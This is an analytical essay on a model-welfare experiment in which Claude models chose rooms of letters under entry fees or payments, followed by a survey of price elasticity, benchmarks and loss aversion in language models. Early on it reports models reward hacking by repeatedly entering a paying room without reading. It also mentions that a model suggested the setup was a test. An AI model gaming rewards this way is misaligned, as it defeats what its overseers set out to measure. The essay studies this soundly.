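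In the reward condition, the program paid on entry whether or not the model read anything. Sonnet 3.7 exploited this most, finishing with an average of 1,150 coins after reading about 12 letters. At 20 coins an entry, that takes at least 57 entries in ten minutes. In one session it reached 1,842 coins and read eight letters. Sonnet 4 passed 900 coins in two sessions. It earned some of its coins by repeating the command to move to room D when it was already there.

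Opus 4 did this less. In one session it collected 306 coins, mostly by going in and out of D. In another it wrote that it needed to resist accumulating coins, forbade itself further visits, and spent most of the remaining time in the hallway. Tagliabue and Dung call the coin collecting reward hacking but hesitate to call it misbehaviour, because they had told the models they were agents reading letters but had never instructed them to read.

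### The elasticity argument

Tagliabue and Dung argue that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were less deterred by A's price than an ordinary buyer would have been. They write that price elasticity for most goods clusters around 1 (ignoring the sign), so a 10 per cent rise in price reduces consumption by about 10 per cent. A cost ten times as much as D, so they conclude that A's share of choices could be expected to approach zero. It stayed at about a quarter or above, which they take to suggest a strong preference.

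With an elasticity of −1, a tenfold price rise cuts purchases to a tenth, not to zero. The elasticity describes small changes, so we have to apply it to a large one step by step. Raising a price by 10 per cent about 24 times in a row multiplies it by ten. Each time, the buyer cuts back to 1/1.1 of the previous quantity, so she ends up buying a tenth of what she started with. If Ana drinks ten teas a week at £1, she drinks one a week at £10 and still spends £10.

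Real elasticities also vary too much to establish whether a quarter is surprisingly high or low. The figure of about 1 comes from a review of 160 studies of food prices by Andreyeva and colleagues. According to a later overview, *The effects of policy actions to improve population dietary patterns*, that review found soft drinks the most responsive category, with an average elasticity of 0.79 and individual estimates from 0.13 to 3.18. If the price rose tenfold, a constant elasticity of 0.79 would leave 16 per cent of the original quantity, while the lowest estimate would leave 74 per cent and the highest less than 0.1 per cent.

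A more basic problem is that no room's price rose tenfold. An elasticity compares purchases of the same good at two prices. For example, Davies, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Food price elasticity estimates in Australia*, found in household grocery purchase records that a 10 per cent rise in the price of sugar-sweetened drinks went with a 12 per cent fall in demand for them. Tagliabue and Dung instead compare two different goods, room A at 20 coins and room D at 2 coins. Suppose Ana buys as many coffees at £3 as teas at £1. She might have bought three times as many coffees if both had cost £1, or she might pay no attention to prices. We cannot tell which from her purchases at one set of prices. To estimate an elasticity for A, the researchers would need sessions in which A cost 10, 20 and 40 coins while the other fees stayed the same.

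The free condition cannot supply the missing price, because a percentage rise from zero is undefined. Dividing the change by the average of the two prices does give a figure, but it is 200 per cent for any rise from zero. A rise from 0 to 20 coins, for example, is divided by an average of 10. On the same formula, Opus 4's letters from A rose by 26 per cent, from 4.6 to 6.0 a session, so its elasticity comes out at about +0.13 whatever the fee.

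The positive elasticity more likely arose because Opus 4 read more of everything than because A's higher price led it to read more of A. Its total rose from 10.7 letters to 16.6, perhaps because the announcement of prices ended its long pauses. The largest increase was in D, the cheapest room, where its reading more than doubled. A's share fell because its reading in the other rooms combined grew faster. This is some evidence against the claim that prices hardly affected Opus 4.

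### Counting the coins

Tagliabue and Dung also published how many coins were left at the end of each session, which limits how often a model can have paid for A. They recorded a balance for eight of Opus 4's ten cost sessions. The last digit of the amount spent gives the minimum number of times the model entered D, because only D's fee is not a multiple of ten. Spending 54 coins, for example, requires at least two entries to D.

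| Session | Coins left | Coins spent | Letters read from A | Most paid entries to A | Fewest paid entries to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 54 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 198 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 134 | 66 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 136 | 64 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 166 | 34 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 156 | 44 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 168 | 32 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 128 | 72 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | 368 | 50 | 15 | 14 |

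Opus 4 spent an average of 46 coins a session. It read 50 letters from A in these eight sessions but could have paid to enter A at most 15 times, or about twice a session. In session 2 it read four letters from A and spent only 2 coins, so it did not pay to enter A. It paid to enter the criticism room at least 14 times. All of this assumes that the program charged the fees as the paper describes.

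The balances don't establish that Opus 4 paid to enter A even once, because 10-coin entries to B and C could account for the rest of the spending. Opus 4 probably paid for A in several sessions, but counting those entries would require the logs.

The model could read so many of A's letters for so few coins because it read some of them before the fees began, and because one fee covered a stay of any length. When it read four letters in one visit to A, each letter cost 5 coins, while a visit to D for a single letter cost 2. A's entry fee was ten times D's, but the difference per letter, which better reflects what the model was getting, could be much smaller.

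Opus 4 finished with an average of 154 of its 200 coins, enough for seven more visits to A. Spending 20 coins on A did not force it to give up visits to other rooms, so even a definite count of paid entries would be weak evidence of how much it wanted A.

Sonnet 4 spent more, about 70 coins a session, but read fewer letters from A. Part of that spending went on paying again for a room it could have stayed in. A researcher who measured desire by money spent would have mistaken this confusion for stronger desire.

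### The defence of an entry fee

Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they charged the model coins to enter a room, and that the letters it was supposed to care about came afterwards. They defend the fee by comparing it to weighted doors, arguing that charging for each letter would have interfered with the behaviour they were counting.

This is a reasonable defence of the cost condition, though a model, like an animal, can pay once and stay longer. Cooper and Mason's remedy, the maximum price paid, requires a series of rising prices, but the rooms had only one price list. The defence does not apply to the reward condition, because mink were never paid for walking through a door and so had no reason to go in and out just to collect a payment.

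Tagliabue and Dung also discuss a stronger objection, based on coin collecting. A model that enters and leaves D without reading is choosing between a large payment and a small one, and its preferences about letters may play no part. They reply that if only coins had mattered, all the models should have maximised them in the same way. But Sonnet 3.7 did so without hesitation, Sonnet 4 did so while writing at length about the tension, and Opus 4 sometimes held back. They infer that the letters influenced at least some of the choices.

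The inference is weak, because models can differ for reasons unrelated to the letters. One model may discover the trick sooner, be more inclined to repeat what worked last time, or write more about its own conduct. The reflections in the diaries are also closer to stated preferences than to revealed ones. The free condition gives better evidence that content mattered. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read two to four times as many letters from A as from any other room, although the program shuffled the rooms at each session and no room paid anything. A test under rewards could keep the payments and swap the letters between rooms. A model that responded only to coins would choose the room that paid 20 coins, whichever letters it held.

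### From preferences to welfare

Tagliabue and Dung wanted to measure preferences because, on some philosophical accounts, a being fares well to the extent that it gets what it wants. This connects a language model's preferences to its welfare only if the model is a welfare subject (a being for which things can go well or badly), and Tagliabue and Dung leave open whether any current model is one.

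Tagliabue and Dung find it encouraging that the two kinds of evidence agreed. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 named certain subjects in conversation, then went to the letters on those subjects when they could go anywhere. Tagliabue and Dung think this fits poorly with the view that language models merely complete patterns or play whatever role a conversation suggests, since one might expect such a system to behave less consistently across settings. They add that defenders of either view could accommodate the results. They conclude that Opus 4 balanced costs and rewards coherently, and call the evidence for the other two models mixed.

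The agreement supports the finding from the free condition, because the same leaning towards certain subjects appeared in two different settings. It gives less support to the claim about costs, which rests on fees that Opus 4 seldom paid and sometimes misunderstood.

Tagliabue and Dung also tested the models' statements with a 42-item questionnaire on psychological wellbeing designed for people. Total scores can range from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178, but its average rose to 204 when the instructions also asked it to put its answer in a block of code. Other irrelevant additions, such as an emoji after every word, raised the score too. The answers within each version were fairly consistent with one another, but the models did not report one stable level of wellbeing across versions. Tagliabue and Dung consider the room experiment more promising, and are uncertain whether either experiment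 measured welfare.

Their welfare interpretation assumes that the models have preferences and some ability to report them, that they understand the letters, and that their reports tend to be accurate. Tagliabue and Dung consider the assumption about accuracy the most contested, because training may encourage evasive answers about inner states and models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In pilot runs, Opus 4 often suggested that the rooms were a test, apparently because the harsher letters challenged its values directly. It stopped saying so in the actual runs, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

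A related worry is that models trained to be helpful choose whatever they think will please the user. Tagliabue and Dung answer that the letters appeared to come from different people with different interests, so there was no one person to please, and that nobody had told the models what to prefer. This makes it unlikely that the models were flattering a particular user, but training could still have made serious conversation about consciousness part of how Claude behaves with everyone.

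The paper lists other limits of the rooms. The models may have regarded things people find unpleasant as pleasant, or the reverse, and may even have interpreted a cost as something good. The wording of the instructions and the structure of the code may have influenced their choices. The setting was very simple, and a model might act differently if its coins had real consequences. The method also requires preferences stable enough to show in behaviour, which much smaller models may not have.

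Tagliabue and Dung considered leaving out room D because it might harm the models, if models can be harmed. They kept it because a test of trade-offs needs something the models might avoid, and because the models could always go elsewhere. They chose the tone of the letters by trial and error. Mild criticism produced the same behaviour as neutral letters, and extreme language could make a model refuse or stop altogether.

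### What later experiments add

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the rooms experiment on a model released in 2026. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) planned a similar behavioural task for eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. One option would have carried a cost or a reward, but he did not build the task in the time available.

Hung asked models about engaging work, repetitive work and criticism in five question formats, using descriptions based on Tagliabue and Dung's rooms. Some formats forced a choice between two situations, and others asked directly for an exchange rate. He then estimated how consistent the differences between models would be under a new set of formats, on a scale from 0 to 1. Criticism scored 0.77, engaging work 0.62 and repetitive work 0.46. Researchers usually look for at least 0.7. The estimates cover only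 five of the models, because Claude and two others gave too many unusable answers. Claude refused 18 per cent of the questions and valued every outcome at exactly zero when asked for an exchange rate. None of the formats required a model to do anything or give anything up, so the scores concern only stated preferences.

The preference for room A in the free condition has better support. Wang and colleagues let 20 models write whatever they liked, then constructed questions that would call for similar writing. When the models had to choose one of two questions and answer it, nearly all of them preferred these "leisure" questions to every ordinary category, such as troubleshooting or relationship advice. The lead was often hundreds of points on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 200-point lead means winning about three times in four. The researchers randomised the order of the two questions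 and corrected for position bias. Like Tagliabue and Dung, they used a model's own free output to decide what to offer it. Their result makes it less likely that the preference for room A was specific to Claude or to those four rooms. It doesn't show what the models would pay, because neither question cost more than the other.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) say the rooms experiment showed that stated topic preferences "often predict costly choices". That fairly describes Opus 4's reading, but the balances don't show how many of those choices cost anything. The rooms experiment also has a different weakness, because rooms full of philosophy and rooms full of insults differ in many ways besides how much a model might like them. Berg and Kaiser avoided this in their own experiment by using two "zones" with meaningless names. A model wrote six short passages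 about being in each zone, then chose one to continue in.

To make one zone better or worse than the other, the researchers used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it processes text. They derived the pattern by comparing activity during passages about states such as contentment with activity during passages about states such as dread. In the most careful version, the model wrote all its passages without steering. The researchers then had it reprocess the same text with steering applied only to the parts about one zone, and switched the steering off before the choice. The text was the same in all conditions, yet in five of seven models, positive steering reliably made the model more likely to choose that zone and negative steering made it less likely. As in the free condition of the rooms experiment, choosing a zone cost nothing.

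Berg and Kaiser also changed the passages to describe another person's visit. Steering had about the same effect, and it also shifted the models' predictions of what a third person, who had visited neither zone, would choose. They conclude that the models treated the zone itself as good or bad for anyone, rather than treating the quality as a record of how their own visit had felt. A model that heads for room A may likewise be treating A as a good room for anybody, which would make its choice weaker evidence about its own welfare.

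## What a choice is compared with: chance, a free condition and the cheaper option

When entry was free, Sonnet 4 took 55 per cent of its letters from room A and Sonnet 3.7 took 26 per cent. When entry cost coins, they took 28 and 27 per cent. Sonnet 4's share fell by about half while Sonnet 3.7's hardly changed, so the two similar figures probably have different explanations.

A comparison benchmark is the pattern of choice an analyst judges a result against. It differs from a reference point, which is the level from which the chooser counts gains and losses. Tagliabue and Dung argue that a share of about 25 per cent should not count as chance just because there were four rooms, since room A cost ten times as much as room D. They are right that chance is not the only possible benchmark, but there are several others, and they can lead to different conclusions.

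### Five benchmarks for one number

Suppose a model takes 25 per cent of its letters from A, the most expensive of the four rooms.

| Benchmark | Share for comparison | How 25 per cent for A looks |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform chance | 25% | No preference |
| The same model's share from A with free entry | 55% for Sonnet 4, 26% for Sonnet 3.7 | A steep fall for Sonnet 4, no real change for Sonnet 3.7 |
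| The share taken by D, the cheapest room | 26% for Sonnet 4, 23% for Sonnet 3.7 | About as popular as D |
| A model that minimises spending | Near zero | A strong liking for A |
| A model that ignores prices | Its share from A when every room costs the same | Unknown, because no session had equal fees |

We would expect uniform chance from a model that is indifferent between the rooms and has no other habit guiding it. Buchanan and Foster point out that with two options, an indifferent model with no bias towards the first should give each label half the probability, and researchers can check this directly in the model's scores.

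What "chance" means also depends on what is random. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, summarises an argument that the economist Gary Becker made in 1962 about a consumer who picks at random among the combinations she can afford. If Ana spends her whole £15 this way, on average £7.50 goes on coffee. That buys 2.5 cups at £3 each but only 1.5 at £5, so she buys less coffee when the price rises, even though she has no tastes. In a passage that Fresh Economic Thinking quotes, Becker concluded that the main evidence that households behave as if they were rational is equally good evidence that they behave as if they were irrational. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that have since used his random consumer as a rival hypothesis.

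A model that spent all 200 coins at random would put an average of 50 into each room, enough for 2.5 entries to A, 5 each to B and C, and 25 to D. A would then get about 7 per cent of entries. If the model instead picked a room at random each time, A would get 25 per cent. A 25 per cent share for A is therefore higher than chance only if chance means random spending.

The free condition shows how far a model leans towards A before prices can affect it. It is an imperfect guide to how the same model would choose if prices had no effect on it, because announcing fees also gives the model new text to read and a balance to take into account. Opus 4 read about 50% more letters in the cost condition than in the free one. Charging the same fee for every room would keep the mention of coins but remove any price-based reason to prefer one room.

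The near-zero benchmark assumes that the model is trying to save coins. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) describes a test of a similar assumption on Google's small model Gemma 2 9B, which was told to pick one of three digits to maximise points. Some versions of the prompt attached a described pain or pleasure to a digit. When the prompt mentioned neither, the model chose the highest-scoring digit all 50 times, so any departure from that digit in the other versions can count as an effect of the pain or pleasure. However, nobody told the models in the rooms to save coins.

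Shopping agents have a reason to save, since they spend a user's money. Estimates in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) imply that GPT-4.1, choosing between two products that differ only in that one costs 10 per cent more, would pick the more expensive one about 44 per cent of the time. With instructions to ignore position and put price first, the figure falls to about 36 per cent. So even an agent told to economise may often choose the more expensive product when the price gap is small. If the default estimate also held for a tenfold gap, the agent would choose the more expensive product less than once in 300 times, so a rate of 25 per cent would be remarkable for such an agent.

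Another difficulty is that the rooms charged for entry, so a model already in A when the fees began could stay and keep reading for free. A model that only minimised its spending might therefore have read more from A than from any other room.

### The argument from the cheaper room

Tagliabue and Dung's reasoning about the 25 per cent share can be written out as follows.

1. The model took about a quarter of its letters from A, although A cost 20 coins to enter.
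2. It knew that it could enter D for 2 coins.
3. D's letters would have served it as well as A's, unless it particularly liked A's subjects.
4. It would rather keep coins than spend them.
5. A model without that liking would therefore have taken far less than a quarter of its letters from A.

They conclude that the model strongly preferred A. The argument does rule out one alternative, a model that has no preference among the letters and tries to save coins. Such a model would choose D almost every time it had to pay, so A's share of its paid choices would be close to zero.

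The assumption that the model wanted to keep its coins is weak. Tagliabue and Dung gave it no reason to, so the evidence has to come from how its behaviour changed when they introduced prices. Sonnet 4's share from A fell by half, which suggests that the fees mattered to it, although its loops and stalls may explain some of the fall. Sonnet 3.7's share did not fall, so the cost condition gives no evidence that it was trying to save coins.

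### Three explanations of the same share

If a model takes 55 per cent of its letters from A when A is free and 25 per cent when A costs 20 coins, it may still like A best but choose it less often because of the price. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports a similar pattern for versions of ChatGPT and Qwen that had learned which of two currencies people preferred. The models followed the human preference and took a safe payment in the favoured currency in 37.5 per cent of runs when this cost nothing, and in 17 per cent when it halved the expected payoff.

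A model could also be indifferent to both the letters and the prices. Such a model would take about a quarter of its letters from each room, both before and after the fees began.

The remaining possibility is noise, where the model's choices vary haphazardly and follow neither the letters nor the fees, for instance because it misreads the list of actions. Over many sessions its average could also be 25 per cent, the same as an indifferent model's, but an indifferent model's choices can still follow a pattern.

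Sonnet 3.7's 26 per cent share from A looks less like chance than like a habit of covering all the rooms. In four of its ten free sessions it read exactly eight letters, and each time it read two from every room. If it had picked a room at random for each letter, it would have split eight letters evenly only about once in 26 sessions. In the other six sessions it also read at least two letters from every room.

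When entry fees were introduced, Sonnet 3.7's share from A rose by one percentage point, with a margin of error of about five, as we would expect from a model that ignores prices. Tagliabue and Dung call the 27 per cent share noteworthy because A cost ten times as much as the cheapest room. But Sonnet 3.7 had shown no clear preference for A when entry was free, so the price had no strong preference to reduce.

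Sonnet 3.7 seems able to respond to coins. In the reward condition, where D paid the most, D's share of the model's letters rose to 49 per cent, from 24 per cent in the free condition. In the cost condition, the model spent an average of only 27 of its 200 coins, so it may have noticed the fees but had no reason to act on them, much as Ana might ignore the price of tea if she had £200 for the week.

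### Experiments that would tell them apart

Changing the prices and the letters separately would help to distinguish these explanations. The table shows invented results for four imaginary models. Each number is the percentage of letters from A, except in the last column, where A and C have exchanged letters and the number is for the room that still costs 20 coins. Fees are the same as in the original cost condition unless the column is marked otherwise.

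| Imaginary model | Free entry | Original fees | A costs 40 | All rooms cost 10 | A costs 2, D costs 20 | Dull letters in the 20-coin room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers A, sensitive to price | 55 | 25 | 15 | 55 | 85 | 6 |
| Indifferent to letters and prices | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Noisy | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Indifferent to letters, saves coins | 25 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 92 | 1 |

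Under the original fees, the first three models look the same. Raising A's fee to 40 coins separates the model that prefers A from the two that respond to nothing. Putting dull letters in the expensive room tests whether the letters drew the model there. If the room's share stays at 25 per cent, the subjects of A's letters cannot explain the original result.

Researchers have long varied how much work animals must do for the same reward. *Motivational assessment of mice using the touchscreen operant testing system* describes mice that could work for milkshake or eat ordinary food for free. When the work required rose from 16 to 40 responses per reward, the mice ate about 15 per cent more of the free food. In *Willingness to work for sucrose*, researchers first gave mice four days of free access to two sugar solutions to confirm that they preferred the stronger one. They then increased the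 work required to get it.

An equal-price condition can also be the starting point for swapping prices. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* (Kearns, 2025) describes experiments that gave rats a fixed budget of lever presses, such as 360, to spend on a drug or an alternative. Each reward initially required 12 presses. The researchers then lowered the price of one and raised the price of the other, adjusting the budget to keep the rats' overall purchasing power the same. Kearns warns that changing both prices at once leaves it unclear which change mattered more. The same would apply to swapping the fees for A and D, so it would be worth also changing A's fee alone.

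Similar controls exist for models that shop. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of products on a realistic shopping site. They used ordinary pairs, then pairs with identical customer ratings, and then those same pairs with the web pages rewritten so that the prices matched too. If an agent still avoids the product that had been more expensive, it must be avoiding something other than the price.

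A researcher can't tell indifference from noise using any of the price lists in the table, but could look at how much a model's choices vary between identical sessions, as with Sonnet 3.7's even splits. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more formal method, estimating a model's preferences and errors together from its choices across 15 tasks. No single task was enough to estimate all the preferences.

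Two of the rooms' designers have since used tighter controls. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) write that behavioural tests often lack matched controls or attach no cost to actions that change a model's state. In their own experiment, they used activation steering with a pattern associated with pain, then told the model to press one of two buttons, which triggered either a harmful or a harmless deletion. A steered version of Qwen 2.5 32B pressed the harmful button 94 per cent of the time. Chance would be 50 per cent, but the difference alone could not show that the pain pattern was responsible, because any disturbance might have had the same effect. They therefore also tried random patterns of the same strength and a pattern associated with fear, and found far fewer harmful choices.

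### Whether the cheaper room was a real alternative

A cheaper option is relevant only if the chooser knows about it. Tagliabue and Dung therefore began each session with a tour of all four rooms, in which the model saw the first 25 words of every letter and wrote a short description of each room. These descriptions and the price list stayed available for the rest of the session, so a model that entered A had good information about what D contained and what it cost.

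Sonnet 3.7 could still lose track of what was available. It often stopped reading because it thought it had answered every letter. From then on, it believed nothing was left in any room, so it was not turning down a cheaper room in favour of A.

The cheaper option must also be a substitute, meaning it can serve the same purpose. If tea becomes cheaper, Ana may buy less coffee, but a cheaper bus ticket gives her no reason to. A model interested in consciousness might have no use for a room of insults at any price. Choosing A over the cheaper D would then show only that it wanted A more than 20 coins.

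In practice, D was sometimes a substitute for A. D's letters often challenged what the models were, and Sonnet 4 sometimes chose them when A seemed out of reach, reasoning that they offered similar philosophical engagement in a harsher tone. The remaining visits to A are more impressive because a cheaper source of philosophy was available. A fall in A's share also need not mean that interest in philosophy was weak, since the models may have pursued some of that interest through D.

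The two rooms could also be complements, which are worth more together than apart, like pasta and sauce. Opus 4 sometimes visited its preferred room and the criticism room in sequence and described them as parts of a "philosophical arc". Kearns reports that rats treated cocaine and a break from the threat of electric shocks as complements. One rat took the two in almost the same proportions even when their relative prices shifted fourfold, so it spent more of its lever presses on whichever had become more expensive. Anyone who looked only at the proportions might have concluded that this rat ignored prices. Sonnet 3.7's steady shares could likewise reflect a preference for variety rather than indifference.

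### Shares of choices, spending and quantities

In the cost condition, Opus 4 read more letters from A, but they made up a smaller share of all the letters it read. Shares of choices and shares of spending can also move in opposite directions.

Kearns describes rats choosing between heroin and the sweetener saccharin. When each required one lever press, the rats chose saccharin about 70 per cent of the time. When the researchers raised the requirement for saccharin to 32 presses, that fell to about 30 per cent. But in 100 choices at that rate, the rats would press 960 times for saccharin and 70 times for heroin, so saccharin's share of their presses rose from about 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Their preference for saccharin seems to have reversed if we count choices but grown if we count presses.

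Neither conclusion is necessary. When only one of the two was available, the rats took 14 doses of heroin at one press each, or 6 portions of saccharin at 32 presses each. That is a ratio of 70 to 30, the same as in their choices when they had both. Their tastes need not have changed, since the new price moved them to a different point on their demand curve for saccharin.

If a model paid to enter each room equally often, room A would account for 25 per cent of its entries but 48 per cent of the coins it spent. A's share of choices therefore doesn't show how much the model gave up for A, and it depends partly on the model's preference for the other options.

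### Different models at the same prices

The best defence of Tagliabue and Dung's reading is that the models behaved differently under identical prices. If having four rooms were enough to produce a share of about 25 per cent, all three models should have ended up near it. But Opus 4 took at least 25 per cent of its letters from A in every cost session and averaged 36 per cent, with a margin of error of about six points. This is good evidence against indifference and noise in Opus 4, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about how a model trying to minimise cost would behave.

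The defence is weaker for the size of the preference. Opus 4 may have stayed closer to its free share than Sonnet 4 did because it had a stronger preference for A's letters, or because it responded less to coins. The reward condition results fit both explanations, since Opus 4 also moved towards the best-paid room much less than Sonnet 3.7 did. Comparing models at one set of prices cannot distinguish a strong preference from a weak response to price.

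## Gains, losses and the chooser's own reference point

In the four-room experiment, choosing room A over room D left a model 18 coins worse off whether the rooms charged for entry (20 coins for A, 2 for D) or paid the model to enter (2 for A, 20 for D). An agent that cares only about its final number of coins should weigh A against D the same way under both price lists. On average, though, all three models shifted their choices further away from A when the rooms paid than when they charged.

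People don't always treat such pairs alike either. Behavioural economists explain this with a reference point, the chooser's own baseline for counting outcomes as gains or losses. But they usually predict that charges will have the larger effect.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky set out the idea in 1979 as part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. In one problem, people imagined receiving 1,000 on top of whatever they already owned, then chose between gaining 500 for certain and an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing. In a second problem, they imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing.

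The final outcomes are the same in both problems: 1,500 for certain, or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Yet most people took the certain amount in the first problem and the gamble in the second. According to prospect theory, they ignored the gift and judged each option as a change from what they had after receiving it.

The theory's value function gives the value of a change of size x from the reference point:

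value of a gain = x^α

value of a loss = −λx^α

When α is below 1, each extra pound matters less than the one before, which economists call diminishing sensitivity. When λ is above 1, a loss counts for more than an equal gain, which is loss aversion. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at about 0.88 and λ at about 2.25.

Suppose someone offers Ana a coin toss in which she would win £10 or lose £5. Winning has a value of 10^0.88, or about 7.6, and losing has a value of −2.25 × 5^0.88, or about −9.3. The average is about −0.8, so she declines, even though the toss would earn her £2.50 on average. With a λ of 1 she would accept. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this example leaves out.)

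Diminishing sensitivity explains the switch between the two problems about gifts. A certain 500 has a value of about 237, while half the value of 1,000 is about 218, so people prefer the certain amount when it is a gain and avoid it when it is a loss. Loss aversion does not explain the switch, because both options in the second problem are losses and multiplying both by λ doesn't change which is better. The same switch in a model's choices therefore shows that the model uses a reference point, but not that it is loss-averse.

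Researchers disagree about how loss-averse people are. *Mimicry without understanding* cites three analyses that pooled earlier studies. One found an average λ of 1.96 across 150 studies, and another found 1.31 across 17. The third reanalysed the data behind the first and found a λ of only 1.07 for lotteries with gains and losses of equal size, presented in no particular order. Whether a model with a λ of 1.2 is less loss-averse than people depends on which of these figures is right.

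### Ownership, expectations and good deals

In 1991 Tversky and Kahneman extended the theory to choices without risk. One of their main examples was an experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler in which some people received a mug and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Others received nothing and named the amount of money they would find as attractive as the mug. Both groups were choosing between a mug and some money, but the owners' typical price was about $7 and the others' was about $3. This tendency to demand more to give something up than one would give to get it is called the endowment effect. Loss aversion can explain it, because only the owners would count giving up the mug as a loss.

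In these examples the reference point is what people already have. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that the reference point is what people recently expected to have. If Ana walks to the café expecting a £3 coffee, paying £3 doesn't feel like a loss, but finding that the café has run out does. A shopkeeper likewise feels no loss when she sells a mug from her shelves, because she expected to sell it.

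Buyers can also judge prices against a reference point. Thaler argued in 1985 that a buyer gets both the value of the item less its price and some pleasure or displeasure at the deal. That pleasure or displeasure depends on how the price compares with a reference price, usually what the buyer thinks is normal or fair. In his best-known example, people imagined lying on a hot beach while a friend went to fetch a beer. They would typically pay $2.65 if it came from a smart hotel but only $1.50 from a run-down grocery, though they would drink the same beer in the same place.

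If a coffee is worth £4 to Ana and the café charges £3.30, she gains 70p of value by buying it. She may still walk out if she thinks coffee should cost £3. A café that writes "£4" on the menu, crosses it out and puts £3.30 beside it is trying to replace her £3 reference price with £4.

### Loss aversion in language models

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) fitted the value function to language models. They showed a model a gamble and seven certain amounts, and asked which amounts it would accept instead of the gamble. They excluded inconsistent answers, such as rejecting one certain amount but accepting a worse one. Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were consistent often enough to analyse. Both were less loss-averse than people. When every outcome was a loss, GPT-4 Turbo favoured gambles, as people tend to, but GPT-4 avoided them.

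In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 classic questions from psychology, repeating each question 100 times. The table shows how often the largest model in each of four families gave the typical human answer instead of the textbook one. Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number.

| Model | The two problems about gifts | Loss aversion | Anchoring |
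|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100% | 66% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Three of the four models switched their answers between the gift problems, as people do. The models disagreed on loss aversion. Each model usually gave the same answer every time, so most of the figures are 0 or 100 per cent, and a hundred repetitions give little more information than one. Descriptions of these experiments also probably appear many times in the models' training data. Bini and colleagues added a summary of prospect theory to the prompt and an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described. On the three questions drawn from the theory, this cut textbook answers by about 29 percentage points and raised human-like ones by about 20.

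Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but more rational answers to questions about probability and evidence. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may partly explain the trend in preferences.

The trend does not seem to have continued for loss aversion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, June 2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose between gambles and certain amounts, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. Each model made 90 choices in each of 30 runs. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. Five of the models took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when it had the higher average payoff, much as a textbook agent would. When the averages were equal, most models usually took the certain amount.

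These results conflict less than they seem to. Someone with a λ of 1.2 and someone with a λ of 2.25 would both refuse an even chance of winning £11 or losing £10, so refusing that one bet doesn't show whether loss aversion is slight or strong. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro may have been only slightly loss-averse. The newer study gives a better measure because it used many different bets, and its results suggest that current models are closer to the textbook model than to the usual estimates for people.

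The same models gave quite different answers when Marks and Vollberg asked how each outcome would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 or more at about 50 and losses of that size at only about −26. When two models rated all the outcomes together in one prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts. The extra weight on gains disappeared in one model and reversed in the other.

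Marks and Vollberg advise caution about reading this as a gap between stated and revealed preferences. A choice always compares two outcomes, while most of the ratings concerned only one. When outcomes could be compared, neither the choices nor the ratings favoured gains much.

A λ near 1 is not necessarily an advantage in a model that acts for someone else. Ana would refuse the toss for £10 or £5, so an agent that accepted it on her behalf would follow textbook theory but ignore her wishes. Marks and Vollberg see no neutral answer to whether an agent should maximise average returns or respect its user's dislike of losses.

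### Mugs, auctions and special offers

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a variant of the mug experiment for several small models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Olmo. In one prompt, each model read a description of a plain white mug and gave the lowest price it would accept to sell it. In another, it gave the highest price it would pay to buy the same mug. Every model's selling price was lower than its buying price, the opposite of the endowment effect.

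The experiment left out ownership, the most important part of the human version. The people in Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's experiment had mugs in front of them, but the model was never told in the selling prompt that it owned one. The words "minimum" and "maximum" may also have pushed the two prices apart. A fairer test would tell the model that it has had the mug for some time, and would ask another group of models to choose between the mug and various sums of money.

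*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports a test that did include a stated endowment. Models from four families bid in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, since a lower bid doesn't reduce the price and may lose the auction. The models bid an average of 2.67 too little. The shortfall grew to 3.40 when the prompt gave them some money and described payment as a deduction from it, and to 3.44 when the prompt described the payoffs in terms of losses.

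According to *Engineering Simplicity*, a naive reading of loss aversion predicts the opposite. But a bidder who sees payment as a loss from her own funds might well be reluctant to pay and so bid less. The result therefore shows that the wording affected the bids, but not whether loss aversion was the reason.

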